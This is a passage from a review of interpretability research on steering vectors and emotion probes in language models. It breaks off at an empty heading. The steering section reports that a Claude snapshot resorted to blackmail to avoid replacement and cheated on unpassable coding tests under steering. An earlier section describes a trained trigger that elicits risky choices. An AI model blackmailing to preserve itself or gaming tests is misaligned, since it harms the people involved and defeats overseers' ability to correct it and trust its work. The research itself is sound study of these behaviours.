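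Zhou and colleagues then looked for verb bias inside the vectors. They fitted a regression to predict each verb's bias from its vector, then moved each vector along the regression's direction just far enough to change the predicted bias. Before editing, vectors from verbs that favour "to" pushed the model harder towards "to". Replacing each bias with its opposite, so that 0.8 became 0.2, reversed this relationship, and giving every verb the same extreme bias removed it. The vectors therefore contained information about verb bias that affected the model's output.

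A verb's bias isn't stated in the prompt, so the model's representation of that bias goes beyond the prompt's wording. But the model can retrieve the bias from the verb alone, and the edits worked as early as layer 5. Working out that a nurse is culpable, by contrast, requires combining several facts from the story.

A better test of contextual inference is whether priming depends on how surprising the example was. When models read actual examples, less expected combinations of verb and structure produce stronger priming. For instance, "to" has more effect after a verb that rarely takes it than after one that usually does. The unedited vectors produced the opposite pattern. They reproduced the general shift towards a structure but not the adjustment for what the model had expected.

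The information needed for that adjustment was nevertheless present. Zhou and colleagues defined an error signal equal to the verb's bias towards "to" if the example didn't use "to", and to that bias minus 1 if it did. A "to" sentence with a verb whose bias is 0.2 therefore has an error of −0.8, and one with a bias of 0.9 has an error of only −0.1. Editing this quantity in the vectors changed the model's preferences by graded amounts, as error-driven learning predicts, but only from layer 15 onwards. This suggests that the model combines the verb's bias with the observed structure in the middle layers.

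Zhou and colleagues interpret this cautiously, because the error signal largely overlaps with the structure itself and they recorded activations only at the verb. They suggest that examples may change both the model's state and how it computes, and a single added vector would capture only the state. Real examples also remain in the prompt, where every later token can attend to them.

In a related experiment, Bigelow and colleagues recomputed their persona vectors with examples already in the prompt and rescaled them to the original length. These vectors steered less strongly than a vector computed from a single question. The researchers could not explain why. So although context and steering add together in the formula, a vector extracted from a longer context is not a compressed version of that context.

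### Trained vectors that don't resemble the obvious difference

Researchers can also train a steering vector, adjusting its numbers by gradient descent until the model behaves as desired. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used such vectors to study out-of-context reasoning, in which a model acts on a conclusion that it could reach only by combining scattered examples from its fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). For example, a model fine-tuned on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities may afterwards name the city as London and answer questions about it, although no training example names it.

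They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. At the single layer they examined, the addition contributed nearly the same direction at every token, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, so fine-tuning had in effect produced a steering vector. Steering vectors trained directly matched or outperformed LoRA at identifying codenamed cities and numerical functions, and at getting a model trained on risky or safe choices to describe its own attitude to risk.

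The trained vector for a codenamed city or function can be compared with the vector obtained by subtracting the activations for the codename from those for the real name, averaged over many uses. Adding this difference in early layers also worked well. For the functions, however, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with these differences, and were no closer to the difference for their own function than to those for other functions. Vectors trained from different random starting points also had low similarity with one another.

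This supports the claim that quite different directions can have the same effect more strongly than Venkatesh and Kurapath's comparison does, because here the vectors clearly changed what the model could do. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the concept and that the trained vectors activate that representation. The vectors' low similarity doesn't rule this out, since later layers may convert them into the same internal state. Some of the difference may also be left over from the random starting vectors, as training would have done little to remove components that had no effect. Comparing the steered activations a few layers later would help test for a shared representation, because they should become more alike if the vectors act through one.

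Wang, Engels and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the vectors taken from the LoRA additions, to see which tokens each would promote without further processing by later layers. For the vector that made the model cautious, the top tokens included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", so it may have worked partly by promoting such words. For the Tokyo vector, the top tokens included "URI" and "engender" and had no apparent connection with the city, so any effect it had on answers about Tokyo probably depended on later layers.

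A fixed vector can even produce conditional behaviour. In another task, the model had to choose risky options when a trigger phrase was present and safe ones otherwise. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a vector that they added at the final token of every prompt, trigger or no trigger, and on new examples of the training task the model chose correctly almost every time. (It could not report that it had such a trigger, and neither could the model fine-tuned with LoRA.)

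Their explanation is that the vector changes the final token's attention queries, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens attention selects. If the trigger is present, attention selects it and retrieves information that favours risk; otherwise there is no such information to retrieve. When they restored the unsteered model's queries in all the layers they patched, the trigger stopped working, though they call this evidence preliminary. In this case, the vector is better described as making the model attend to the trigger than as adding a fixed amount of "risk" to the log odds. Its effect on prompts without a trigger wouldn't reveal this.

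### Hewitt's counterexamples to linearity

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which concepts that don't logically interfere have directions at right angles under a suitable measure of angle. Steering one concept would then leave the others unchanged. According to the paper, however, three independent directions can't all be at right angles to each other in a two-dimensional space, and a model with more concepts than dimensions has the same problem.

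Overlap makes a direction harder to isolate, but the concepts could still be linear. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) maintains that the evidence overwhelmingly supports the view that they are. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the hypothesis more directly, through two principles that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah set out in 2024. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector in the same direction represents more of the same concept. "Composition as addition" means that the sum of two concept vectors represents both concepts together.

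Scaling a steering vector does not always change the intensity of a single behaviour. Hewitt trained one direction that steers a model for four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, with each task produced only at its own dose. Someone who tested the direction at only one dose would have given it one label and missed the other three behaviours. Adding vectors does not always combine their effects either. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for one task and whose sum steers for an unrelated third.

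Hewitt concludes that the model processes these directions in a highly nonlinear way. But competition between outputs can produce similar patterns even when every output's score is linear in the activation. In the model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, increasing the dose makes a token more likely only while its M exceeds the average M of the tokens the steered model would write at that dose. That average rises with the dose, so most tokens become more likely, reach a peak and then decline. Experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues on eleven language models confirmed their predictions. If whole tasks competed in the same way, different doses along one direction could favour different tasks.

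Competition between tasks can also explain how adding two vectors together could make a model perform a task that neither vector produces alone. Suppose that a model performs whichever of three tasks has the highest score, and that all three start at zero. One vector adds 3 to task A, subtracts 3 from B and adds 2 to C. The other subtracts 3 from A, adds 3 to B and also adds 2 to C. With only the first vector, the model performs A, and with only the second, it performs B. With both, the effects on A and B cancel, so the model performs C, which has a score of 4.

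This explanation only works if the tasks exclude one another. A model can write negatively and in French at the same time, and if it read each property from the activation separately and linearly, adding more of the vector would not make it stop writing negatively. How much nonlinearity Hewitt's experiments demonstrate therefore depends on how much the tasks compete. The amount of nonlinearity matters less for naming vectors, because even in the linear example, a vector that selects task A contains a good deal of C.

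One objection is that these vectors are unnatural because gradient descent was used to find directions with strange properties, whereas a difference of means comes from activations that the model produces on real text. Hewitt rejects this, arguing that trained vectors steer better while preserving output quality, and that an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is itself an odd object that the model may never produce. Hewitt invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and allows that such a definition may exist.

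The reply is fair about steering. A difference-of-means vector also moves activations to values they would not otherwise reach, at least at high doses, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues' results on rising and falling probabilities concern vectors of this kind. But a vector that steers better isn't necessarily a better guide to how the model represents a concept without steering. We could call a dose natural if the steered activation stays within the range found on ordinary text that has the property. Hewitt's vectors might fail that test, and if so, we could learn little from them about a probe that only detects guilt in ordinary stories.

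Hewitt objects to assuming that a vector behaves linearly without testing it, particularly in safety work. Hewitt doesn't deny the weak version of the hypothesis, that some directions behave linearly in some contexts, and credits that version to Smith's 2024 post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

### What "the vector encodes X" can mean

If Bigelow and colleagues' formula held everywhere, we could simply say that a vector encodes X if each unit of dose adds the same amount to the log odds of X in every prompt. The reversals, the conditional vector and Hewitt's four doses are all exceptions to this rule. A workable claim that a vector encodes X therefore has to include the conditions under which the rule holds, such as the layer, the range of doses and the kinds of prompt.

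The effect of an added vector also depends on what later layers do with its direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares steering across 24 families of concepts. Difference-of-means vectors worked best where the model's own output layer could already decode the concept from the activation. The steering effect correlated with how well the output layer could do this (0.72 to 0.87). In Llama 8B, a vector for a continent raised the target probability by up to 0.77, while vectors for odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01. The activations contained information about odd and even, but in a form that adding a vector couldn't use.

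A failure to steer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a property. The same correlation is also a reason to doubt successes, because a direction that the output layer can read directly may work simply by making certain words more likely. The Tokyo vector is useful without such a direct route, so the correlation can't be a general test of whether a vector encodes something.

A vector's measured effect also depends on which output is examined. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same vector at the same strength while a model answered a questionnaire about its attitude to risk and while it performed a risk-taking task. Across four models and nine ways of making vectors, the directions that changed what the models reported were largely separate from those that changed what they did.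 Yet Wang, Engels and colleagues had trained vectors on risky choices that also changed how Gemma described itself. The difference may come from the models or from the way each group made its vectors. The label "risk-taking" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the vector changes choices, self-descriptions or both.

A stricter definition would require the vector to contain the model's own component for the concept. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested this by breaking steering vectors for 950 concepts into the features of a sparse autoencoder. The matching feature appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. The autoencoder may be partly responsible, since it may divide concepts differently from the labels or describe its features badly. Still, a vector's effect on behaviour doesn't guarantee that the vector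 contains the feature with the same name.

A defensible claim about a guilt vector might be that adding it at a given layer, at doses between 0 and 2, raises the log odds that the model will blame a character by similar amounts in stories with and without crime words. This claim would still hold if a dose of 10 had a completely different effect. It would not show whether the model uses that direction when it reads a story without steering. Testing that requires measuring activations on ordinary stories.

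## Reading experiments: emotions, guilt among them, conveyed without emotion words

In 2026, several researchers tested whether emotion vectors and probes respond to more than vocabulary. They used texts that convey an emotion without naming it, either by leaving out the emotion words or by changing only a number. Guilt appears mainly in the work of Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, whose 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 include one for "guilty".

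### Building the emotion vectors

For the stories used to derive these vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues told the model never to use the name of the emotion or a direct synonym, and to convey it through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. The model wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a towed car or a grandmother's ring in a pawn shop, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all.

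The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions. Because every emotion uses the same hundred topics, this subtraction largely removes the effect of topic, but it leaves differences in what happens in the stories. In a "happy" story about the pawn shop, a man recognises the family ring and buys it. In the "guilty" one, the man has pawned the ring himself and hidden this from his fiancée.

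Readings along the vectors still sometimes varied for reasons unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components that together explained half of the variance in those activations, and projected them out of every vector. Their main findings also held without this step. The projection removes directions that are prominent in neutral text, but it may not remove a cue that accompanies emotions and is rare in neutral dialogue. Bodily distress is one such cue, and it is common in the stories. The guilty characters have tight chests, shaking hands and a cold feeling in the stomach. Characters in the published "nervous" and "desperate" stories wipe their palms on their jeans, as a guilty character does, but those in the "calm" and "proud" stories don't, so subtracting the average probably leaves some of this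 cue in the vectors.

The published "guilty" stories also don't separate feeling guilty from being culpable. One character skipped a safety inspection, nearly killed a contractor and falsified the paperwork. Another bought a house in a hurry and finds the previous owner's love letters. Both feel bad, and none of the five samples has a culprit who feels fine. The vector therefore comes from a contrast whose guilty stories always include the feeling but vary greatly in the amount of wrongdoing.

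Within the stories, the vectors responded most strongly to passages where a reader would infer the emotion or a character expresses it. Sofroniew and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors mainly represent the emotion, but say some confounds probably remain. Those passages also contain physical cues such as shaking hands, so testing this interpretation requires new texts.

### Twelve scenarios and their leftover cues

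In a first test on new texts, the researchers wrote 12 messages to the assistant, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. They recorded the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, and compared it with 12 emotion vectors. The activation for each message tended to match the vector for that message's emotion best.

In the message for guilt, the user forgot their mother's birthday, and she found out that they had been at a party. The message ends with "I feel terrible." This phrase isn't a synonym for guilt and would fit the sad or desperate scenarios almost as well, so it can't easily explain why the "guilty" vector in particular responded. But it makes it explicit that the user feels bad, which leaves the model less to infer. Several other scenarios have similar cues. The angry user wants to scream, the loving one feels "grateful", and the inspired one asks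 how to channel "this motivation". The message from the nervous user, who can't stop thinking of ways an interview could go wrong, comes closer to a purely situational description. With one message per emotion and no bag-of-words baseline, the experiment can't show how much these cues contributed.

Where the reading is taken also complicates the result. Sofroniew and colleagues separately tested eight messages for which a suitable reply would have a different emotional tone from the user's. Readings at the end of the user's message hardly correlated with readings at the colon (0.11). The colon readings predicted the emotional content of the reply better (a correlation of 0.87) than the end-of-message readings did (0.59). A high "guilty" reading at the colon could therefore reflect what the model is about to write to somebody who feels guilty. The model would still have to recognise the situation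 to plan such a reply, but it might not use this vector to represent the user's guilt.

### Changing only a number

A better way to rule out vocabulary and tone as explanations is to change only a number in the prompt. In one prompt, the user reports taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain, and the amount varies from safe to dangerous. Readings for fear and other emotions changed with the amount, in line with how alarming a human reader would find the situation.

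Sofroniew and colleagues compared activations across layers for two versions of one such prompt. In both, a user says that they feel great, that they have just taken Tylenol and their pain is gone, and that they would like help getting more. The dose is 1,000 milligrams in one version, which is ordinary, and 8,000 milligrams in the other, which is life-threatening. At the digit that differs, early layers showed no clear difference along the "terrified" vector. In later layers, activation along the vector was higher for the overdose, and the difference was largest at the colon before the reply.

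The Tylenol comparison is the strongest evidence in the study that an emotion vector can respond to an inferred property. The prompts differ only in the number, and their words express pleasure. The early-layer results also make it unlikely that the vector is just responding to an 8. The remaining explanation is that the model associates large amounts of Tylenol with overdose, and the inference consists mostly of applying that knowledge to the user's message. The vector also responded on the user's tokens, where it could not have reflected the user's stated mood. It tracked the danger of the situation, and the label "terrified" could mislead because nobody in the conversation is afraid.

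Negation shows a similar pattern. When a user said they were or were not feeling an emotion, early layers responded to the emotion word either way, but by the late layers the response to the negated version had dropped to near zero. A probe on early layers would therefore count "I don't feel guilty" as guilt, while one on later layers might not.

Junyuan Hong's *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (2026) repeats this part of the study on a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same number of emotions and stories. Nine of the 12 scenarios matched their own emotion's vector best. Six number prompts, each measured for fear, happiness, sadness and calm, gave 24 trends, and 19 of them went in the expected direction. The plotted values run from −1.5 to 2.0, so they can't be cosine similarities as labelled, but rescaling them would not change the direction of a trend. The number prompts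 are more informative than the scenarios, which are reused from the original study with their leftover cues. Neither study reports a number prompt for guilt.

### Whose emotion the vectors follow

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the current phrase and the words about to come, and that no single person's state stays continuously active along them. A person's guilt, by contrast, usually persists through unrelated activities such as ordering lunch.

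The model can still recover a person's emotion when that person is mentioned again. In 16 prompts of the form "one person is calm but the other is angry", a later mention of either person, even by a pronoun, brought back that person's emotion in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. Attention probably retrieves the emotion from the earlier tokens. A guilt monitor that read only the latest token could therefore miss guilt that the model had represented ten sentences earlier and could still use.

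The researchers also looked directly for a persistent emotional state. They generated dialogues in which a character's emotion was openly expressed, hidden, or irrelevant to the conversation, and trained a probe to tell 15 emotions apart. On held-out dialogues, the probe was right 39% of the time when the character discussed a neutral topic and 71–83% of the time in the other conditions, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran the probe on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages contained little recognisable emotion, so the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues rather than a persistent emotional state.

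To learn how the model tells speakers apart, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote dialogues in which they assigned each speaker's emotion independently. The vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker's. The same two sets of vectors worked whether the speakers were a human and an assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the model seems to have no separate guilt vector for itself. The vectors built from stories are closer to the current speaker's set than to the other speaker's.

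Of all the current-speaker vectors, those for "sorry" and "guilty" are closest to the vector for "the other speaker is angry", with cosine similarities of 0.36 and 0.34. Adding that vector to a neutral greeting made the model apologise. A monitor for guilt in an assistant's replies might therefore be partly detecting customers' anger.

For concealed emotions, the researchers extracted separate vectors from dialogues in which a character had reason to feel one emotion but displayed another. These vectors responded to denials such as "I am not angry" and had very low cosine similarity with the story vectors for the same emotions. When users criticised the assistant and it answered calmly, the vector for denied anger responded but the story vector for anger did not. Detecting guilt that a character hides would probably require a different vector from the one built on stories of people who show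 it.

### Steering with the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. They took 64 activities, ranging from explaining science to defrauding elderly people, and asked the model to choose between them in pairs. They then converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that scored higher on the "blissful" vector tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that scored higher on "hostile" tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

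They then split the activities in half and added an emotion vector at the tokens describing one half, at a strength of 0.5 (half the length of the average activation). The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303, on a scale from about 520 to 2,890. Across 35 emotions, steering changed preference more when the vector's readings correlated more strongly with preference (a correlation of 0.85).

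Some of this effect may come from the model misreading the options. When the researchers asked for a description of defrauding elderly people and added the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, the output described this as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, the output no longer mentioned fraud. Much of the link between emotions and preferences also depends on whether an emotion is pleasant. The ratings therefore show that the vectors have a pleasant–unpleasant component that affects choices, but they provide little evidence about what distinguishes guilt from sadness.

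Hong's replication reproduced the correlations between readings and preferences but not the steering effect. Adding a "content" vector lowered the average rating by 4.6 points, adding a "hostile" vector raised it by 0.7, and only three of 35 vectors shifted ratings in the expected direction. Hong attributes the reversal to Llama rating unsafe activities lower when steered toward pleasant emotions, and the effect's small size to Llama's narrower range of ratings. But Llama's range was only 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, which explains little of the gap between 212 and 4.6. The choice of layer may matter more. Sofroniew and colleagues got a strong effect only when they steered in the middle layers, although readings predicted preferences about equally well across layers. Hong steered at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so the steering effect may have failed to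 replicate for reasons unrelated to what the vectors encode.

The misbehaviour experiments are more relevant to meaning because their outcomes are actions rather than emotional words. In one, an assistant learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, while subtracting it, or adding "calm", lowered it to zero. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone can't explain the increase.

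In another experiment, the assistant had to write code that passed a set of tests no honest solution could pass. As the steering strength of the "desperate" vector rose from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one published transcript from a run steered with this vector, the assistant shows no sign of desperation as it works out a trick that passes the tests. This would be unexpected if the vector worked only by making words like "desperate" and "urgent" more likely. The vector might still encode something narrower than desperation, such as pressure to finish the task.

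There is no comparable result for "guilty". Steering with it made the model complete "He feels" by describing a man who is ashamed and guilty, but a vector for guilt vocabulary would do the same. The researchers also asked a steered model what had just happened, to check whether the vectors had absorbed the plots of the training stories. With "guilty" added, the model said it had no access to that information and didn't describe a story event such as a pawned ring. This is only weak evidence that the vector hadn't absorbed the plots, because most replies to that question barely showed the intended emotion either.

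### Vignettes without emotion words

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested probes on vignettes that a clinical psychologist had written without emotion words, phrases of sentiment or descriptions of inner states. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, and a photograph beside a small urn. The 96 vignettes cover eight emotions: ecstasy, admiration, terror, amazement, grief, loathing, rage and vigilance. Guilt is not included. Each emotion appears in three topics; grief, for example, appears in stories of bereavement, a ruined career and a break-up. Each vignette has a neutral counterpart on the same topic.

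The models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each before and after instruction tuning. Probes distinguished emotional vignettes from neutral ones with an AUROC of 1.000 in all but one model, where it was 0.999. When identifying the specific emotion, probes scored 0.999 to 1.000 on ordinary texts that contain emotion words, but 0.933 to 0.989 on the vignettes. The drop was 5–7% in the smallest models and 1–2% in the others.

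Keeman concludes that the models perform two separate computations, one that detects whether a text is emotionally significant and another that identifies which emotion it conveys. Emotion words help only with the second. The results show that probes don't need an emotion's name. A probe trained on texts with emotion words reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, and one trained on the vignettes reached 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words.

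Whether the probes detect emotional meaning is less certain. Keeman checked the vignettes against lists of about 20 to 25 words per emotion, plus lists of positive and negative words, and found very few matches. This check misses other words that can indicate an emotion, such as "urn". The paper doesn't report a bag-of-words baseline trained on the vignettes and their neutral counterparts, which would have measured how much the vocabulary alone reveals. With 192 texts of roughly a hundred words each, such a classifier might do very well.

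Detection reached its ceiling in early layers, between 9% and 38% of the way through the models. Keeman interprets this as a fast, keyword-independent detector and compares it to the brain's rapid detection of emotional significance. But early-layer activations are also closest to the individual words, so a probe that relied on situational vocabulary would reach its ceiling early too. The Tylenol prompts, which contain no telltale word, could be told apart only in later layers.

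To check that the probe didn't merely respond to vivid writing, Keeman applied it to 24 richly detailed texts about things like watchmaking and tidal flats. At the first layer examined, where Keeman calls the probe "effectively a bag-of-words classifier", it gave these texts an average probability of 0.32 of being emotional. That figure fell below 0.17 by layer 7 and reached 0.04 at layer 10. In the same small Llama model, the probe had already reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the main texts at layer 4. Because the probability for the vivid texts was still falling after that, the perfect score can't show that the signal at layer 4 was independent of vocabulary. The results at layer 10 are better evidence of that independence.

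The control rules out vividness as an explanation, but little else. Keeman deliberately left human stakes, relationships, danger and urgency out of the 24 control texts, so a probe that detected only that something important was happening to a person would still pass. A stricter control might describe an undertaker's ordinary working day, with urns and photographs but nobody grieving.

Keeman also copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on the vignettes, at the token just before the model names the emotion. Keeman counted a patch as successful if it shifted the model's answer towards the source text's emotion. When source and target conveyed the same emotion, 75–87.5% of patches succeeded at the best layers, though there were only eight such pairs. All 17 patches between texts conveying different emotions succeeded.

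Keeman infers that the patch transfers a general signal of emotional significance, which helps the model read the target text correctly whatever emotion the source conveyed. This inference doesn't fit the stated measure of success. If an activation from a text about rage is patched into a run on a vignette about grief and the answer shifts towards rage, the patch has transferred information about the specific emotion. A general signal would have made the answer "grief" more likely, which would have counted as a failure. Keeman's reading fits the result only if success actually meant naming the target's emotion correctly. Reporting separately how often the patched model answered "rage" and "grief" would settle the question. Since the patch goes in just before the answer, it may also carry a largely prepared answer, which would be weak evidence of how the model understood the story.

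Keeman used three topics per emotion to test whether the models group vignettes by emotion or by subject. The tests, one for each of eight emotions in each of six models, checked whether vignettes for the same emotion were more alike across topics than vignettes for different emotions. None of the 48 results remained significant after correction for multiple testing, though grief came closest to significance in two models. With only four vignettes per topic, the tests had a 20–40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so the result is inconclusive.

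### A larger set of matched texts

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) addresses the shortage of texts with a set of 480. The set contains 192 vignettes covering the same eight emotions in six topics, 192 matched neutral texts, 48 vignettes that convey milder emotion, and 48 texts that are vivid but neutral. The paper offers the set for others to use and reports no new experiments on models' activations.

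The neutral vignettes closely match the emotional ones. In a vignette for rage, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund, which shows a zero balance and six withdrawals signed by his brother. In the neutral version, the statement shows modest growth and six automatic deposits. The characters, objects and number of transactions stay the same, and the two versions are 82 and 81 words long.

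Keeman checked this matching with three existing text-analysis tools. According to a lexicon that links words to specific emotions, the vignettes contained slightly fewer emotion words (6.0%) than the neutral texts (7.1%). A general sentiment word list separated the two sets, though far from perfectly. Keeman traced this separation to situational words like "death" and "died" and found no emotion labels among the words responsible. A small neural network trained to classify emotions in Reddit comments rated the vignettes as more emotional than the neutral texts, with an average probability of 0.44 against 0.24. However, it named the right emotion in only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words, mostly because it labelled nearly everything disgust.

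Keeman guarantees that emotion keywords can't distinguish a vignette from its neutral partner, and the set seems to meet that standard. But other words can still distinguish them. "Withdrawal" and "deposit", for example, separate the two stories about the college fund, and the success of the sentiment list shows that such differences add up across the set. A trained bag-of-words baseline is still missing.

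The six topics should help to separate emotion from subject matter, and researchers could build steering vectors from the matched pairs. Keeman argues that such vectors are needed because the texts used in earlier work, including Anthropic's stories, mark the emotion with its vocabulary. This claim is too strong for Anthropic's stories, since their prompt also banned the emotion's name and direct synonyms. The new set's advantage over those stories is that each emotional text has a close neutral partner.

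### What averaged word meanings can reproduce

*The Pain Axis* (2026) includes the kind of baseline that Keeman's experiments lack. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg built a difference-of-means vector for pain in 25 open models. Their 200 sentences describe either pain (physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive) or one of five controls, such as fear or harmless bodily sensations. The set has two versions, one written from a rigid template in which only a word or two changes and one in freer language. On held-out sentences in freer language, the vector separated pain from the controls with an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00.

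The researchers then applied the same method to four sets of static word embeddings, which assign each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Averaging these over a sentence ignores word order and context. The averages still separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, so the words alone are enough for most of the separation, even though the researchers had chosen the controls to resemble pain. High AUROCs on texts without emotion keywords are therefore weak evidence of inference unless a baseline like this does much worse.

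The embeddings did not reproduce other, more informative properties of the vector. The vectors from the template and from the freer sentences pointed in more similar directions in the language models (cosine similarity 0.61) than in the embeddings (0.14 to 0.30). Tagliabue and colleagues also measured the vector's response to 420 short conversations. In the language models, the response was 1.03 standard deviations higher when the user mistreated the model, for instance by insulting it or rejecting its work, than when the user was suffering. In the embeddings, this difference was between −0.44 and 0.30. The ranking of the kinds of conversation also differed.

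Two further controls checked the effect of the mistreatment's wording. Insults address the model as "you", so the researchers wrote praise and sympathy that did the same. These scored −0.03, compared with 0.43 for mistreatment. The researchers also redirected the insults, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". Average scores for the different types of insult ranged from 0.25 to 0.70 before this change and from −0.15 to 0.19 after it. The rewritten conversations keep nearly all the same words, so the vector must respond partly to who is being insulted.

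The same results cast doubt on the name "pain". The vector separates sentences about pain almost perfectly, but conversations with users in physical pain, from a broken arm or a kidney stone, scored lowest of all 21 kinds, below casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues propose that the vector represents harm to the model itself, but acknowledge that their test can't distinguish the model's pain from that of whoever is speaking, because they recorded activations when the model was about to reply. Anthropic found that the same current-speaker vectors apply to any pair of characters, so the vector could plausibly represent the pain of any speaker.

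### Typical situations and the missing test for guilt

Across these designs, probes and vectors clearly can respond to an emotion when the text contains neither its name nor close synonyms. Vivid writing doesn't explain the responses either. The number prompts rule out nearly every explanation based on wording, but only for a few emotions such as fear. Subject matter is harder to rule out, because Anthropic balanced the topics when building its vectors but not the events within them, and Keeman's tests of topic had too little statistical power.

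The most serious remaining alternative is that the model associates typical situations with emotions. Forgetting a mother's birthday is a stock example of something people feel guilty about, and a model could learn that such stories go with guilt without inferring whether this particular person was at fault. It would still pass a keyword-free test, because it would have to combine words into a situation, which a bag-of-words classifier can't do. It would go wrong when a detail changed whether the person was at fault, for example if the mother had asked her children not to call that day because she would be travelling. A vector that tracks culpability should respond much less to this version, but none of these studies made such a comparison for guilt.

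The number design could be adapted to test for guilt. In one version, a parent might write, "I read on the label that the limit was 5 ml, then gave my son 5 ml." A second version would change the dose to 50 ml. The larger dose should raise a "guilty" reading, but it should also raise fear for the child. A third version could reverse the order of events, as in the nurse pair, so that the parent reads the label only after giving the 50 ml. The danger would be the same, but the parent would not have known the limit when giving the dose. If the "guilty" reading fell and the "afraid" reading did not, the difference would be hard to explain by the words, the topic or the typical situation.

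## Reading and steering experiments: what the writer of a prompt intends

A model often has to infer what a writer wants from it. Someone who shares a poem without comment may want praise or criticism, and the reader has to work out which from the circumstances. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) tested whether models represent this kind of intent, using pairs of messages that end in the same words.

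### Identical endings

In Kwon's messages, a person shares something they have made and wants the model either to recognise it as an accomplishment or to critique it. One message opens with "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." The paired message opens with "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Both end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon combined 60 objects with eight wordings of each kind of opening to make 120 messages, and recorded the activation just before the model's reply.

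The two messages end the same way, so a probe can't tell them apart by the words closest to the reply. It could still rely on wording from the opening, because attention can carry "blunt" and "flaws" forward. Kwon showed how easily this happens with a deliberately leaky version, in which the two kinds of opening used distinctive words and the test messages repeated wordings from the probe's training. The probe scored perfectly at every layer Kwon examined, including layer 6 of 36.

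*Emo-H2A* (2026) studies a robot whose facial expressions follow a language model's activations. It compares 200 positive remarks, each quoted once after a description of something going well and once after something going badly, which makes the remark sarcastic. The reading for pleasantness was 0.19 lower in the sarcastic version, and it also fell at the same keyword within the quotation, so the activations on identical words depend on context. But this doesn't establish that the model recognises sarcasm. The bad news contains unpleasant words of its own, and a model that merely carried the mood of the first sentence into the second would produce the same drop.

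Kwon's main experiment deals with this by holding out wordings. The probe trains on seven pairs of openings and is tested on the eighth. A bag-of-words baseline trained and tested the same way scored 0.48, no better than guessing. In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe's accuracy was 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24, while probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 0.61 at these layers. Five other models also reached 1.00, and the six models come from four families, so the result isn't peculiar to one model. Two models scored 0.99 before any instruction tuning, so the result doesn't come from training to be an assistant either.

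However, the word baseline is weaker than it looks, because a bag-of-words classifier treats "flaws" and "mistakes" as unrelated, whereas a model's activations for them are similar from the start. A probe could therefore generalise to a new wording just because that wording contains another word related to criticism. Averaged word embeddings, the baseline that Tagliabue and colleagues used for pain, would have measured this effect. The rise in accuracy with depth counts against the simplest version of this objection. The leaky test shows that information about wording had already reached the last token by layer 6, but accuracy on new wordings was only 0.74 at that layer. Kwon also uses only eight wordings of each intent, regardless of how many objects they are combined with.

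The openings also differ in that "be blunt" is an instruction, unlike "I'm proud of this one". Kwon therefore wrote a version in which both senders make a request, one of them being "please just celebrate this with me". The probe's best accuracy was still 0.96 to 1.00 in four models. The word baseline rose to 0.69, since people who want celebration and people who want criticism ask in different words.

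### When the sender doesn't say what they want

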